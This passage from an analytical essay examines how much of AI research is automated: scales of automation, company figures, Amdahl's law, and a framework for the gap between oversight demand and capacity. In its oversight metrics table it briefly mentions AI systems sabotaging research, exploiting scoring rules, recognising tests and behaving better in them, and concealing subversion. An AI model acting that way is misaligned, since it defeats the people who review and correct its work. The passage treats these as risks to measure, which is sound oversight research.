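Random search did badly in this space. Even for fitting a linear relationship, only about one random program in ten million was good enough, and evolution was five times as efficient at finding one. When the data came from small neural networks, random search found none. The search strategy therefore mattered far more here than in the DARTS space, where almost any choice worked.

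People still specified a lot. Real and colleagues chose 65 operations, limiting them to what people typically learn by the end of high school. They divided every program into three parts, called Setup, Predict and Learn, which built in the idea that a program should make a prediction and then learn from the correct answer. Programs received one example at a time, which ruled out any technique that works on batches. For the backpropagation experiment, they restricted the search further by allowing only the operations that a two-layer network needs and fixing each part at the length of a known solution. They acknowledge that even the broader search space contains an implicit human bias.

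People also did considerable work after the search. Some evolved programs contained an expression that happened to give a good learning rate on the original tasks but would not on others. To adapt such a program to a new task, a person had to find the line and replace it with an adjustable number. This changes the program itself, so it is neither selecting nor authorising. It would count as intervening if the run included adapting the program to the new task, and as work on a finished product if the run ended with the search.

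"From scratch" fairly describes what the algorithms contain, at least in the main search. It is a less accurate description of the problem the software had to solve, because people had set up that problem so that a learning algorithm was the natural answer.

### Learning from other people's code

Human involvement is harder to assess when a language model generates the network, because the model's training text included code for networks that people designed. The programmers who published that code did not specify the later run and probably had no idea it would happen, but they contributed to its output.

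Some human contributions are direct. *NNGPT* puts human-designed networks in its prompts and also trains its language model on existing networks with some layers blanked out, so that the model learns to fill in the gaps. According to the paper, the tool that extracts reusable parts from public code worked without manual intervention, but people had written that code, much of it for widely used libraries.

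In other cases, the human contribution has to be inferred. When three versions of Claude had to design a network to model fluid moving through porous material, all three proposed a Fourier neural operator, a type of network that researchers had already developed for such physics problems. The models would have encountered the design in their training text, which is enough to explain their choice even without an example in the prompt.

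Jeong and colleagues fully trained the first working network that the language model proposed before the model had seen any scores, which gives a rough idea of how much such prior knowledge contributes. It was sufficient for the task called Language, where this network had an error of 0.32%, far below the published record. On CIFARTile, the first network's error was 69.6%, and the result depended on the run itself, in which 160 trials with feedback reduced the error to 11.2%.

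The ideal test would compare two language models that differed only in whether their training data included code for human-designed networks. That would be very expensive, and a model trained without such code might not be able to write a network at all.

No person designed the new network, but it relies heavily on designs by people, and the share of human design varies from task to task. Human engineers also learn from published designs, and nobody credits a textbook's author with every network a student builds. That is a good reason not to call the programmers the designers of the new network.

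### Choosing which papers to submit

*The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of the same name that proposes research ideas, runs the experiments and writes papers about them. The team submitted three of the system's papers to a workshop on negative results at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. One received scores of 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, high enough for acceptance. According to the team, no one intervened in the work or edited it after the topic was chosen.

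People did the following:

1. They gave the system the theme of the workshop, and it produced about 20 ideas.
2. They changed the prompt to ask for applications in areas such as finance and public health, which produced about 20 more.
3. They chose three ideas, two from the first batch and one from the second.
4. The system carried out each idea several times with different random starting points, writing a complete paper each time.
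5. They read the papers and submitted the best one for each idea.

Yamada and colleagues call the choices in steps 3 and 5 "meta-selection" and compare them to a professor deciding which students' work is ready to submit. Nobody edited the code, results or text, so the claim that no human intervened holds within each run.

Whether it also holds for the project depends on where a run begins. If each batch of ideas is a separate run, changing the prompt was part of specifying the second run. If one run extends from the first idea to the submission, the change was an intervention, because people looked at what the system was doing and redirected it. The change may not have affected the accepted paper, which probably came from the first batch because it concerns a general technique for training networks.

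Selection could have had a much larger effect. If one paper in ten were good enough for the workshop, submitting a paper at random would succeed 10% of the time, but someone who could reliably recognise the best of five would succeed 41% of the time (1 − 0.9⁵). Nobody ran the counterfactual test, which would require submitting a randomly chosen paper for each idea.

Yamada and colleagues respond that they could have avoided this choice by sending every paper to the reviewers. But the reviewers, who were also people, would then have done the selecting, and the result would have been one acceptance out of a larger number of submissions. The team's other, stronger defence is that they wanted to know whether the system could produce at least one acceptable paper. Selecting the best is a legitimate way to find that out, but a poor way to estimate how good the system's typical paper is.

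People also kept control over what was published. Before submitting, the researchers had agreed with the organisers to withdraw any accepted paper, so the successful one was never published. Their own inspection had found that about 57% of its test data overlapped with its training data. Through these steps, people determined what happened to the result without intervening in the run.

### A profile of involvement

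Since the four kinds of involvement vary independently, a single label such as "autonomous" or a number on a scale of automation leaves out most of what a reader would want to know. A profile records each kind separately. The table compares the Würzburg laboratory's vision pipeline with a typical frontier developer. The second column can only be general, because *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) reports significant gaps in the data on how far these companies have automated their research.

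| Kind | Vision pipeline (*NNGPT*) | Frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Specifying | People supply the task, dataset, measure of success, computing budget, prompt templates and first examples. The language model writes each network. | People set research priorities and budgets. AI systems write much of the code and can suggest or rank ideas. |
| Intervening | None needed in a normal cycle. | Engineers watch large training runs and step in when something looks wrong. Researchers may leave coding agents unsupervised. |
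| Selecting | Software keeps networks that pass its checks. People chose which fine-tuned language models to use in the pipeline. | People judge which results to pursue, with AI systems helping to analyse them. |
| Authorising | Accepted networks enter the public collection automatically. | People decide on major releases. Agents may have permission to take smaller actions without approval. |

The profile shows that the vision pipeline depends mainly on specification, but people also did some easily overlooked selection while building it. The laboratory compared 18 fine-tuned versions of its language models on their ability to recommend training settings and installed the best ones. This choice would easily pass the counterfactual test, because some of the rejected versions rarely or never produced valid settings. A description of only the unattended cycles would omit it.

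At the frontier developer, people contribute at every stage, but the table can't show how much. "People set research priorities" could describe a director who spends weeks weighing alternatives, or one who accepts the first item on an AI system's list. Chan and colleagues suggest surveying how AI contributes to high-stakes decisions, such as whether to start a training run, and listing the actions that AI systems may take with or without human approval. These records would help to distinguish the two cases.

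A complete list of approvals would not show whether anyone had used their judgement. Suppose a company requires a person to approve every network before release, and that person approves 200 networks in a month without opening a file. They are involved, because no network can be released without their approval, and they may be legally responsible for what happens next. But the company would have released the same 200 networks if a script had approved them all automatically.

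A careful approver who read everything and found 200 sound networks would leave the same record as one who approved them all without reading carefully. The difference would appear only if one of the networks were bad, such as a tumour detector that never reports a tumour. The careless approver would approve it with the rest, while the careful one might stop it, depending on how well they understood what they read.

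## How the degree of automation is measured

Engineers rated automation long before anyone tried to automate AI research. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who studied how people control undersea robots, published a scale of ten levels. At the lowest level, a person does the whole job. Halfway up, the computer chooses an action but carries it out only if the person approves. At the highest level, the computer decides and acts alone.

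In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens argued that one rating per system is not enough. They separated four functions (gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out) and gave each its own level of automation. For example, a developer might leave the image classifier training overnight. A script records the accuracies and plots them, the developer looks at the plot in the morning and picks the next design, and another script trains it. Software does all of the gathering and carrying out, part of the analysis and none of the choosing. Averaging the four levels would hide the fact that a person makes every decision.

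*ZGCM-1* (2026) describes an open model for mathematics and web search. Nine of the project's core contributors each rated 11 kinds of development task on a five-level scale of autonomy. Running experiments and deploying the model reached level 4, at which agents plan, act and try again within objectives that people set. Designing the architecture and the learning algorithm sat at level 2 and never went above 3. The team concluded that rating each task describes autonomy better than assigning one level to the whole workflow.

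Architecture came out low even though language models design whole architectures unaided in the pipelines for small networks. In a large model, people choose the architecture themselves, probably because a failed trial costs much more.

### Epoch AI's scale

The best-known scale for AI research comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. Economists who study automation usually start from O\*NET, a database that breaks about 1,000 American jobs into tasks. But the first task in its closest match to a researcher at a frontier company is analysing problems to develop solutions "involving computer hardware and software", which covers nearly everything such a researcher does. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) therefore proposes a more detailed list for this occupation, with over sixty tasks in six categories that follow the research cycle. The "Run" category,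 for instance, covers monitoring training runs and keeping large hardware clusters and the public service working. Epoch split a task in two if its parts could plausibly be automated at very different times.

Each task gets a rating from 0 to 5.

| Rating | What AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0: Not used | Nothing | All of the work |
| 1: Marginal | Occasional lookups, brainstorming or polishing of text | The same work as before |
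| 2: Assists | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Mostly drive, and review everything |
| 3: Collaborates | Large chunks, under close direction | Make the decisions and put the pieces together |
| 4: Leads | Most of the task, end to end, from a high-level request | Supervise, correct the course and approve the results |
| 5: Autonomous | The whole task | Little or nothing |

The same level number can mean different things on different scales. At Epoch's level 4, a person still approves the results. In *ZGCM-1*, human approval of consequential decisions belongs to level 3, and level 4 requires only that people set the objectives and constraints.

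Epoch AI calls its own ratings quite subjective and the list a first attempt. It also points out that some tasks might disappear instead of being automated. For example, human researchers write memos to summarise their findings, but AI systems might share findings in other ways. Future systems could also make progress in ways that do not resemble human research at all, in which case the list would miss most of what mattered.

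A percentage based on such a list also depends on how finely the list divides the work. Suppose a list has ten tasks and AI leads two of them, or 20%. Splitting one of those two into four smaller tasks, all led by AI, raises the share to 5 of 13, or 38%, although nobody's work has changed. Weighting tasks by the hours people used to spend on them would solve this problem, but someone would have to estimate the hours.

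### One system, three ratings

Two other frameworks from autumn 2026 use different criteria. Sarma and colleagues at RAND introduced a taxonomy of activity relevant to recursive self-improvement. Their main finding about current systems is based on whether a system sets its own research agenda and whether it designs its own successors. They also name three quantities that would show how far automation has progressed: the share of research that AI has automated, the computing power used for experiments that AI directs, and the share of model improvement that comes from AI-generated ideas. Epoch's scale covers only the first.

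The other framework comes from *The Last AI Built by Humans*, a September paper by Duan and colleagues that had not been peer-reviewed. According to Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?*, the framework places systems on five levels by their ability to improve themselves. People lead development at the lower levels. At higher levels, a system identifies its own weaknesses and decides how to address them, and at the highest level it improves its own method of self-improvement.

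*Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) applies this scale to its own system, in which a coding agent writes programs that let a simulated robot stack bowls or hang up a mug, then revises them based on how they performed. The paper places the system on the first three levels and doesn't claim the fifth. In 26 of 34 rounds, the revised program beat one written from scratch. In a further experiment, full revision brought 10.2 extra successes out of 45, while an agent that kept its previous program but didn't see the main test results gained 8.7. Because there were only three runs, the paper claims no statistical significance, but most of the self-improvement seems to have come from keeping the previous program.

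Amazon's A-Evolve-Training, which post-trained a language model for a logic puzzle competition, shows how far the three frameworks can differ. The ratings here are estimates based on the system's published description.

| Framework | What it asks | A-Evolve-Training |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | How much of each task does AI do? | 4 or 5 for running experiments and choosing the next ones; 0 for choosing the goal |
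| RAND's two tests | Does the system set its own agenda? Does it design its successor? | No to both |
| Five levels of self-improvement | How much of its own improvement does the system handle? | Above 3, with a trace of 5 |

The trace of level 5 comes from the "meta agent", which rewrote the other agents' instructions and so slightly improved the improvement process itself. But the system fails RAND's first test because people picked the competition and decided which score counted. It fails the second because the puzzle-solving model never took over the agents' work. On Epoch's scale, the system's rating depends on the task, so no single number would be fair.

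Conversely, a script that trains whatever network it receives, day and night, would get a 5 for that task on Epoch's scale but could not improve itself. All three ratings also omit hardware. Peter Bentley, a computer scientist at University College London, told Live Science that a system cannot recursively improve itself unless it can also enhance its hardware and test itself exhaustively in the real world.

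### What the companies' figures count

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, published in September 2026, uses Epoch's scale. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "leads" (level 4) 26% of the company's AI research and development as of August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work is at level 3 or above, and none of the measured areas has reached level 5. The company examined Slack messages and other internal work records, and its own models did the rating.

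That last point is an obvious weakness. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges it, along with the lack of any standard method. If Claude always slightly overstates its own contribution, the measured level is too high but the rise is real. Work records are also uneven, because an engineer may mention on Slack that they handed a task to an agent but leave no record of an afternoon spent thinking about what to try next.

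A moderate increase in the average degree of automation could explain the rise from under 1% to 26% in six months, because a small shift in the average can greatly change the share of tasks above a threshold. Suppose the degree of automation across tasks follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of half a level. Raising the average from 2.84 to 3.68, a gain of 0.84 of a level, would then increase the share of tasks that reach level 4 from 1% to 26%. The same curve puts 91% of tasks at level 3 or above in August, which fits Anthropic's other figure. This is only an illustration, since nobody has published the underlying distribution, but it suggests that extrapolating from the 26% alone is unwise. Another gain of the same size would raise the share to about 85%, and later gains would change it little.

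The share of code written by AI is an older and simpler measure. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's merged code (code accepted into its main codebase) in May 2026. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, puts the share at over 90% by November. Google has reported a share of 75% for its new code, which includes software unrelated to AI research.

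Even at these percentages, people could be writing as much code as before. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. If an engineer used to write and merge 100 lines a day and now merges 800, of which Claude writes 80%, the engineer still writes 160 lines, more than before. At 90%, the engineer writes 80. Many engineers have in fact stopped or nearly stopped writing code themselves, but one can't tell that from the percentage alone.

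Claude can write code without deciding what the code should do. If a researcher specifies an experiment in detail and Claude writes every line, the task is at level 3 even though Claude wrote 100% of the code. The figures of over 80% of the code and 26% of the research can therefore both be accurate.

OpenAI mostly reports things other than how much of its research is automated. In September it announced an automated "research intern", which the Los Angeles Times describes as a system for well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is a claim about what the system can do. Help Net Security's September report on the announcement added that people had to intervene in over half of the agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours. A task can therefore count as a success even if the agent needed human help.

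Anthropic's closest equivalent figure looks much better, but the two figures aren't comparable enough to show which company's agents need less help. Anthropic sorts tasks by how open-ended they are, while OpenAI sorts them by length, and Anthropic has another copy of Claude judge the outcome. In May, Claude succeeded in 76% of coding sessions on the most open-ended problems, up 50 percentage points from six months earlier. A session counts as a success only if no corrections were needed.

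OpenAI also publishes measures of agent use. By November its research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour, according to Pistillo and colleagues. Agents therefore account for 85% of all workdays (5.7 out of 6.7), though an agent's workday is surely not worth the same as a person's. A chart reproduced by the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) shows the median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on coding agents rising from almost nothing in February to around $600 in late August. He guesses that staff had gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. A more expensive model would raise spending even if researchers handed over no more of their work.

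| Figure | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Claude "leads" 26% (Anthropic, August) | Research work that Claude models rate at level 4 or above | How important each piece of work is |
| Over 80%, later over 90%, of merged code (Anthropic, May and November) | Accepted code that Claude wrote | Who decided what the code should do |
| 75% of new code (Google) | Code that AI generated, across the company | How much of it concerns AI research |
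| "Research intern" (OpenAI, September) | Ability to do well-defined tasks | How much research the system does |
| 5.7 agent workdays per human workday (OpenAI, November) | Time agents spend working | What the agents achieve |

Only one of Anthropic's published tests bears directly on research judgement. The company found 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude the work up to that point and asked for a next step. A second Claude, which could see how the session ended, then compared the model's suggestion with the researcher's choice. It preferred the suggestion in 51% of cases for the best model of November 2025 and in 64% for the best model of April 2026. With 129 cases, each percentage has a margin of error of eight or nine points. The comparison with people is also unfair, as Anthropic acknowledges, because the company deliberately picked moments when the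 researcher had chosen badly. The trend between models is therefore more informative than the comparison with people.

### Why share of work is not speed

Suppose a project takes 100 hours, and AI makes 90 of them ten times faster. Those 90 hours become 9, the other 10 stay as they were, and the project takes 19 hours. It goes 5.3 times faster, not ten times. Even if the 90 hours became instantaneous, the other 10 would limit the speed-up to ten times. In general,

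speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

where *p* is the share of the original time that AI speeds up and *s* is how many times faster that part becomes. This is Amdahl's law, which the computer designer Gene Amdahl proposed in the 1960s for machines with several processors. Companies have met it in practice. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that the company calls its own situation a textbook example, because human code review now holds up everything else.

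The share *p* has to be a share of time, but most published figures measure something else. If a researcher spends 30% of the week writing code and AI writes all of it ten times faster, 100% of the code is automated, but the week's work as a whole goes only 1.37 times faster.

The formula also shows why the last few tasks matter. People originally did all the work in the 100-hour project, and their remaining 10 hours make up more than half of the 19 it now takes. Automating half of what remains would save 5 hours and raise the speed-up from 5.3 to 7.1, although it covers only 5% of the original work. Pistillo and colleagues expect companies to keep automating because each further step brings a larger gain than the one before. They cite Anthropic's statement that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. Removing the wait would make a session five times shorter,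 but it might save the researcher much less time, because the researcher is often busy with other sessions during the wait.

Amdahl's law describes how long one project takes, but a person who directs several agents can also run more projects at once. If each project needs 10 hours of human attention, 100 hours of attention are enough for ten projects instead of one. Output per person then rises tenfold, although each project goes only 5.3 times faster. This requires enough computing power for all ten projects and enough good ideas to make the extra nine worth running.

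Researchers' own estimates of how much faster they work with AI may be too high. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 members of its research teams, and the median answer was that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. For a fourfold gain, the tasks AI sped up must have made up at least 75% of their working time without it, even if AI made those tasks instantaneous. If AI made them five times faster, the share must have been 94%. Both shares are possible but high for a period when Claude led far less than 26% of the work. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower.

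A randomised trial that METR ran in 2025 gives a reason to distrust such polls. Sixteen experienced programmers did 246 tasks on software they knew well, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. Afterwards they estimated that AI had cut their time by 20%, but it had made them take 19% longer. The tools of early 2025 were far weaker than today's, so the trial is weak evidence of how fast anyone works now. But it does show that skilled people can misjudge even whether AI has made them faster or slower, and a poll of staff has no comparison group to reveal the mistake. Employees of an AI company may also have more reason than most to believe in its product.

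A better measure would be how quickly the models themselves improve. According to a METR report that Pistillo and colleagues cite, Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, and its internal AI systems were likely contributing. Other causes, such as more computing power or more staff, may also have played a part, so AI's contribution could be smaller than the doubling suggests. The finding also covers only well-specified tasks, at which AI is already strongest.

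Anthropic's engineers merge eight times as much code as before, its researchers estimate that they produce four times as much output, and its models improve perhaps twice as fast. These figures come from different months and baselines, so they don't form a proper series, but the decline from code to progress is what one would expect if each stage in between has its own delays. For example, a training run that needs three weeks of computing takes that long whoever wrote the program. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, two researchers at METR and seven other economists work through simple models of how AI may accelerate AI research, partly because METR wants to know whether to expect capabilities to grow even faster.

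### What a high score says about people

On Epoch's scale, a rating of 4 means that somebody still supervises the work and approves the results, while a rating of 5 means that people do little or nothing within that task. The rating doesn't cover who chose the task or who will decide what to do with the result. Of the four kinds of human involvement, the scale measures intervening most directly. It captures specifying, selecting and authorising only if they are listed as tasks and rated separately.

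*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that any claim about autonomous self-improvement has to specify both the degree and the location of human involvement, and a single percentage gives at most the degree. For example, two companies that each report 90% of their research at level 5 would have the same index, even if people at one spend the remaining 10% choosing research directions and deciding which models to release, while people at the other replace faulty hardware and tidy up the typesetting of papers and agents choose the directions.

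People can also read too much into the figures in the other direction. Pistillo and colleagues take the rise to 26% to mean that agents increasingly handle important decisions such as safety assessments and deployment. The definition of "leads" doesn't support that, because an agent can lead a thousand debugging tasks without being involved in a deployment decision. Their own report separates doing the work, reviewing it and making decisions, and finds decision-making the least advanced of the three, with people still setting the overall direction and approving major steps. That breakdown is more useful than the headline figure and follows much the same idea as Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens had in 2000.

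No independent series of measurements appears to exist. In October 2026, Sarma and colleagues found no systematic reporting on any of their three quantities, and a month later Pistillo and colleagues described disclosure as voluntary, sporadic and different at every company. Epoch's ratings come from outside the companies, but they record one group's judgement at one date. Anthropic plans to publish its index regularly and has encouraged competitors to do the same. A series from several companies would show changes over time, but readers would have to trust the companies' figures unless outsiders could check the work records behind them.

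## How automation changes the need for oversight and the capacity for it

A company can know how much of its research it has automated and still not know whether its staff understand what the AI systems are doing. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) treats oversight of AI development as separate from the extent of automation. It defines oversight as understanding the process and exercising informed control over it to get the desired results, for example by reviewing AI-generated work for errors. By this definition, an engineer who follows a training run closely but has no authority to stop it isn't overseeing it, and neither is a manager who approves 200 networks without examining them.

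Their framework has four quantities:

- Oversight demand is how much oversight the work needs.
- Oversight capacity is how much people could achieve with their expertise, time and tools.
- Achieved oversight is how much they actually exercise.
- The oversight gap is demand minus achieved oversight.

Suppose a team produces 120 changes a week that need careful review. Its reviewers have time for 100 but read only 60 because a deadline takes priority. That leaves a gap of 60 changes. Hiring more reviewers would cover 20 of them, while the other 40 go unread because the team put the deadline first. Real oversight can't be counted in units like these, and people who weigh safety against speed and cost differently will disagree about how much is needed. Chan and colleagues therefore ask whether demand for oversight is rising or falling and don't try to determine its absolute level.

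### How automation could narrow or widen the gap

Chan and colleagues list effects in both directions, and several of them come in pairs.

| What automation affects | How it could narrow the gap | How it could widen the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' time | AI does routine coding, so people have more time to review | Companies employ fewer researchers, or people spend the spare time on making models more capable |
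| Understanding | Agents leave logs and written reasoning that people can inspect | People lose hands-on knowledge of the code, or can't follow the results |
| Monitoring | Software can watch agents continuously, which staff would not accept for themselves | People give an agent its instructions and stop watching |
| Errors | More capable systems may make fewer mistakes than people | AI may make more mistakes, or mistakes that are harder to notice |

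Automation also increases the need for oversight by producing more code, experiments and decisions. If it speeds up progress, each decision matters more, because approving the next model could mean approving a much larger jump in capability than it does today. And if a company needs far fewer researchers, a handful of people could make dangerous decisions with hardly anyone in a position to object.

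Chan and colleagues use programming as an analogy for how automation might help people control more complex systems than they could handle directly. Most programmers write in a higher-level language and no longer read the processor instructions that a program called a compiler produces from it. They can ignore those instructions because compilers follow a precise specification and rarely go wrong. But a request to a coding agent is much vaguer than a program, and the agent may carry it out differently each time.

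### Telling which is happening

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes 14 metrics, ten of which relate to oversight. Two of the ten, surveys of AI's role in high-stakes decisions and lists of what AI systems may do without approval, came up earlier as ways to describe human involvement. The table shows six others.

| Metric | What it would indicate | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Share of sabotage attempts that a company's checks catch when testers instruct an AI system to cheat | Capacity | The test environment may be unrealistic |
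| Tests of whether models deceive, sabotage or exploit scoring rules | Demand | Models increasingly recognise tests and may behave better in them |
| Hours that researchers spend reviewing AI output | Achieved oversight | An hour of review can be careful or careless |
| Share of AI-generated work with defects, by level of review | The gap itself | It includes only defects that somebody found |
| Real incidents in which AI systems subverted research | Demand | Successful concealment lowers the count |
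| Number and seniority of researchers | Capacity and achieved oversight | Hiring also depends on funding and strategy |

The defect rate is the most direct measure, but it is easy to misread because it also depends on how much review the company does. Suppose a company finds defects in 5% of AI-written changes in one quarter and 8% in the next. If the level of review stayed the same, the AI is probably making more mistakes. If the company doubled its review effort, it may just have found more of the defects that were there. If it cut review, the true increase is probably larger than three percentage points. Chan and colleagues therefore want companies to record who reviewed each piece of work, how much AI helped with the review, and whether the defect was found before or after the work went into use.

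These records would take more effort to collect than any of the other oversight metrics recommended to companies. Time records, permission lists and surveys about decisions are easier, so a company that starts with the easy metrics will learn about the gap only indirectly. Most of the metrics also measure automation that has already happened, so by the time they look alarming, it may be late to respond.

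### The argument from volume

The most common case for expecting the gap to widen is about quantity. It runs as follows:

1. AI increases the amount of work faster than people's capacity to review it grows.
2. The number of errors per piece of work doesn't fall enough to compensate.
3. Automated review doesn't catch the difference.
4. So more errors escape than before.

In other words,

escaped errors = amount of work × errors per piece of work × share that nobody catches

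and the argument is that the first factor rises by more than the other two fall. Each of the three premises is an empirical claim, and the evidence for them is uneven.

### Output and attention

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026, using records of 196,212 pull requests and of how much each developer used AI. A pull request is a proposed change to a program that colleagues can inspect before it is merged. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

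| | Before | By the end of the study |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share on which a reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |
| Share merged | 91% | 85% |

Output per developer rose by a factor of 2.09. AI accounted for only part of this, and He and colleagues' preferred estimate of its effect is a factor of about 1.5. More developers were also active, so the total number of pull requests rose by a factor of 3.1. The number of reviewers rose by a factor of only 1.5, so each had about twice as many pull requests to review. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61, which added to the reading.

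Combined with the growth in volume, these shares imply that the number of pull requests that drew a human comment rose by about two thirds, while the number that no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, and most of the additional reviews were approvals without comment. Towards the end of the period, the company began to let software approve some changes on its own.

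This strongly supports the first premise at one company, though its unlimited tool budgets and many new projects made it a favourable setting for AI. Evidence from public code is more mixed. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of merged open-source changes made by people with AI had no outside review or comment. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that prominent AI developers and other organisations with AI projects typically reviewed AI-assisted changes somewhat less often than others, but this difference disappeared when the data were weighted by contributor.

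The best evidence about code inside a frontier company is Anthropic's statement that human code review has become a new bottleneck. The company expects that once AI writes code as well as people do, people will stop writing it and only review it. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one kind of error a thousandfold. The engineer overseeing the work estimated that it would have taken a person four years. Anthropic doesn't say how much of its code people still read, so outsiders can't tell whether review slows the company down because reviewers are thorough or because there is so much code.

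One reply is that people don't need to read everything if they look in the right places. A study that Anthropic published in February 2026 gives this some support. Its coding agent, Claude Code, normally asks the user to approve each action, but users can switch on automatic approval. According to Blockchain News, new users did so in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. In the extract reproduced by CFA UK's *Technology and Innovation Community*, Anthropic interprets this as people moving from checking each action to stepping in when they need to.

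That may well be how skilled supervision works, but there are less flattering explanations for the figures. Someone who approves every action can stop a bad one by refusing it, while someone on automatic approval has to interrupt, so more interruptions don't necessarily mean more supervision. According to the study's text, as reposted in The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026), users may also partly be adjusting the product to preferences they already had. People who reach 750 sessions are also those who liked the agent enough to continue. The number of interruptions also doesn't measure how many mistakes got through in the turns nobody interrupted.

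### Errors per piece of work

AI would have to make far fewer mistakes than people for the extra volume of code to do no harm, since eight times as much code with the same error rate contains eight times as many errors. Anthropic's staff don't fully agree about the quality of Claude's code, but many think it was worse than human code in late 2025 and about equal by June 2026. The company expected it to become better than human code within the year.

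The data from He and colleagues are more encouraging. The share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo earlier changes, often because they caused trouble, fell slightly even as human review declined. AI-written changes were merged as often as others of similar size, and their authors were no more likely to open a bug fix in the following two weeks than to open a new feature. If a lot of bad code had been getting through, some of these figures would probably have been worse.

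These measures are crude, as He and colleagues point out. A change is reverted only if somebody notices a problem, and a company that reviews less may also notice less. Stable shares can also hide rising totals. He and colleagues estimate that, at the level of AI use reached in April 2026, developers opened 1.8 times as many pull requests and 1.4 times as many reverts as they would have without AI. Reverts per change therefore fell by about a fifth, even though the total rose. Bug fixes rose by a factor of 2.6, more than changes in general, but the records don't show whether they repaired old faults or new ones that AI had introduced.

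The argument from volume includes the new defects that get through but leaves out the old ones that people and AI systems remove. A company that lets through 100 more defects a month but removes 150 old ones has better software than before. Anthropic's 800 fixes are an example of work that nobody would otherwise have done.

Fixing mistakes later works less well in AI research than it does for a website. When a button on a website breaks, a frustrated user reports it. A mistake in an experiment may instead lead a team to a false conclusion, and the team then bases its next ten experiments on that conclusion. A fault in the software that monitors agents may also hide other faults.

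### How much automated review would have to catch

The following figures are invented, to show how the factors combine. Suppose a company's code contains 100 defects, and reviewers who read all of it catch 60. Forty escape. Now output rises eightfold with the same error rate, so there are 800 defects, while the reviewers' hours stay the same and cover one eighth of the code. They still catch 60, which leaves 740. To keep the number of escapes at 40, automated review must catch 700 of those:

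700 / 740 = 94.6%

or about 95%. If people stopped reviewing altogether, the figure would be exactly 95%, so at this volume their work hardly affects the total.

The required rate depends heavily on the assumptions.

| Assumption | Defects left by people | Escapes allowed | Automated review must catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same error rate | 740 of 800 | 40 | 95% |
| People read the riskiest eighth, which contains half the defects | 560 of 800 | 40 | 93% |
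| Errors per line fall by half | 370 of 400 | 40 | 89% |
| Errors per line fall to one eighth | 92.5 of 100 | 40 | 57% |
| Same error rate, but escapes may grow with output | 740 of 800 | 320 | 57% |

Choosing well which code to read makes surprisingly little difference to the count, although it could matter a great deal if the riskiest code also contains the worst defects. The last row relaxes the standard, requiring only that quality per line doesn't decline. That may be fair for an ordinary product, since forty escapes in eight times as much code is a far better record than the company had before. The stricter standard makes more sense where a single serious failure could cause a disaster, because eight times as many escapes means many more chances of one.

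An automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes to Anthropic's code. Anthropic reports that this tool would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai service. This result isn't comparable to the 95% figure because those bugs had already escaped whatever checks the company used at the time, so they were probably harder to find than most.

It is fairer to apply the figure only to the defects that people miss. In the invented example, people would catch 480 of the 800 defects if they had time to read everything, and would miss the other 320. If automated review caught all 480 and a third of the 320, 213 would escape. That is over five times the original 40, but the rate would fall from 40 to 27 per 100 defects. A tool like this could therefore improve the average quality of the code even as the total number of escapes grew. Anthropic doesn't report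 how many false alarms the tool raises, and those also take up reviewers' time.

Automated review may also do worse on AI-written code than on code written by people. Suppose a language model wrongly assumes that a function returns its results in order, and writes a program that relies on this. A second copy of the model reviews the program, makes the same assumption and finds nothing wrong. If a third copy writes a test using data that happen to be in order already, the program passes that too. A human reviewer who had once had trouble with that function might have spotted the mistake.

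Shared blind spots of this kind limit how much extra reviewers can help. Two reviewers that each catch 78% of defects and make unrelated mistakes would together catch 95% (1 − 0.22²). But suppose the model that writes the code and all the automated reviewers miss the same 10% of defects, or 80 of the 800 in the example. People reading an eighth of the code would catch about 6 of those, and the other 74 would escape however many copies of the reviewer the company ran. The company would miss its target of 40 even if automated review caught every other defect.

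It is unclear how common such blind spots are. Chan and colleagues warn that existing checks may catch human errors better than AI errors, but they give no measurement. The Kirgis study offers some evidence to the contrary, since its AI reviewers often found the same faults in AI-written papers as the human experts did. Recognising a fault can be easier than avoiding it. A company can also use a reviewer from a different developer or run the program on real data, so that the check doesn't depend on the author's assumptions.

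### A record too large to read

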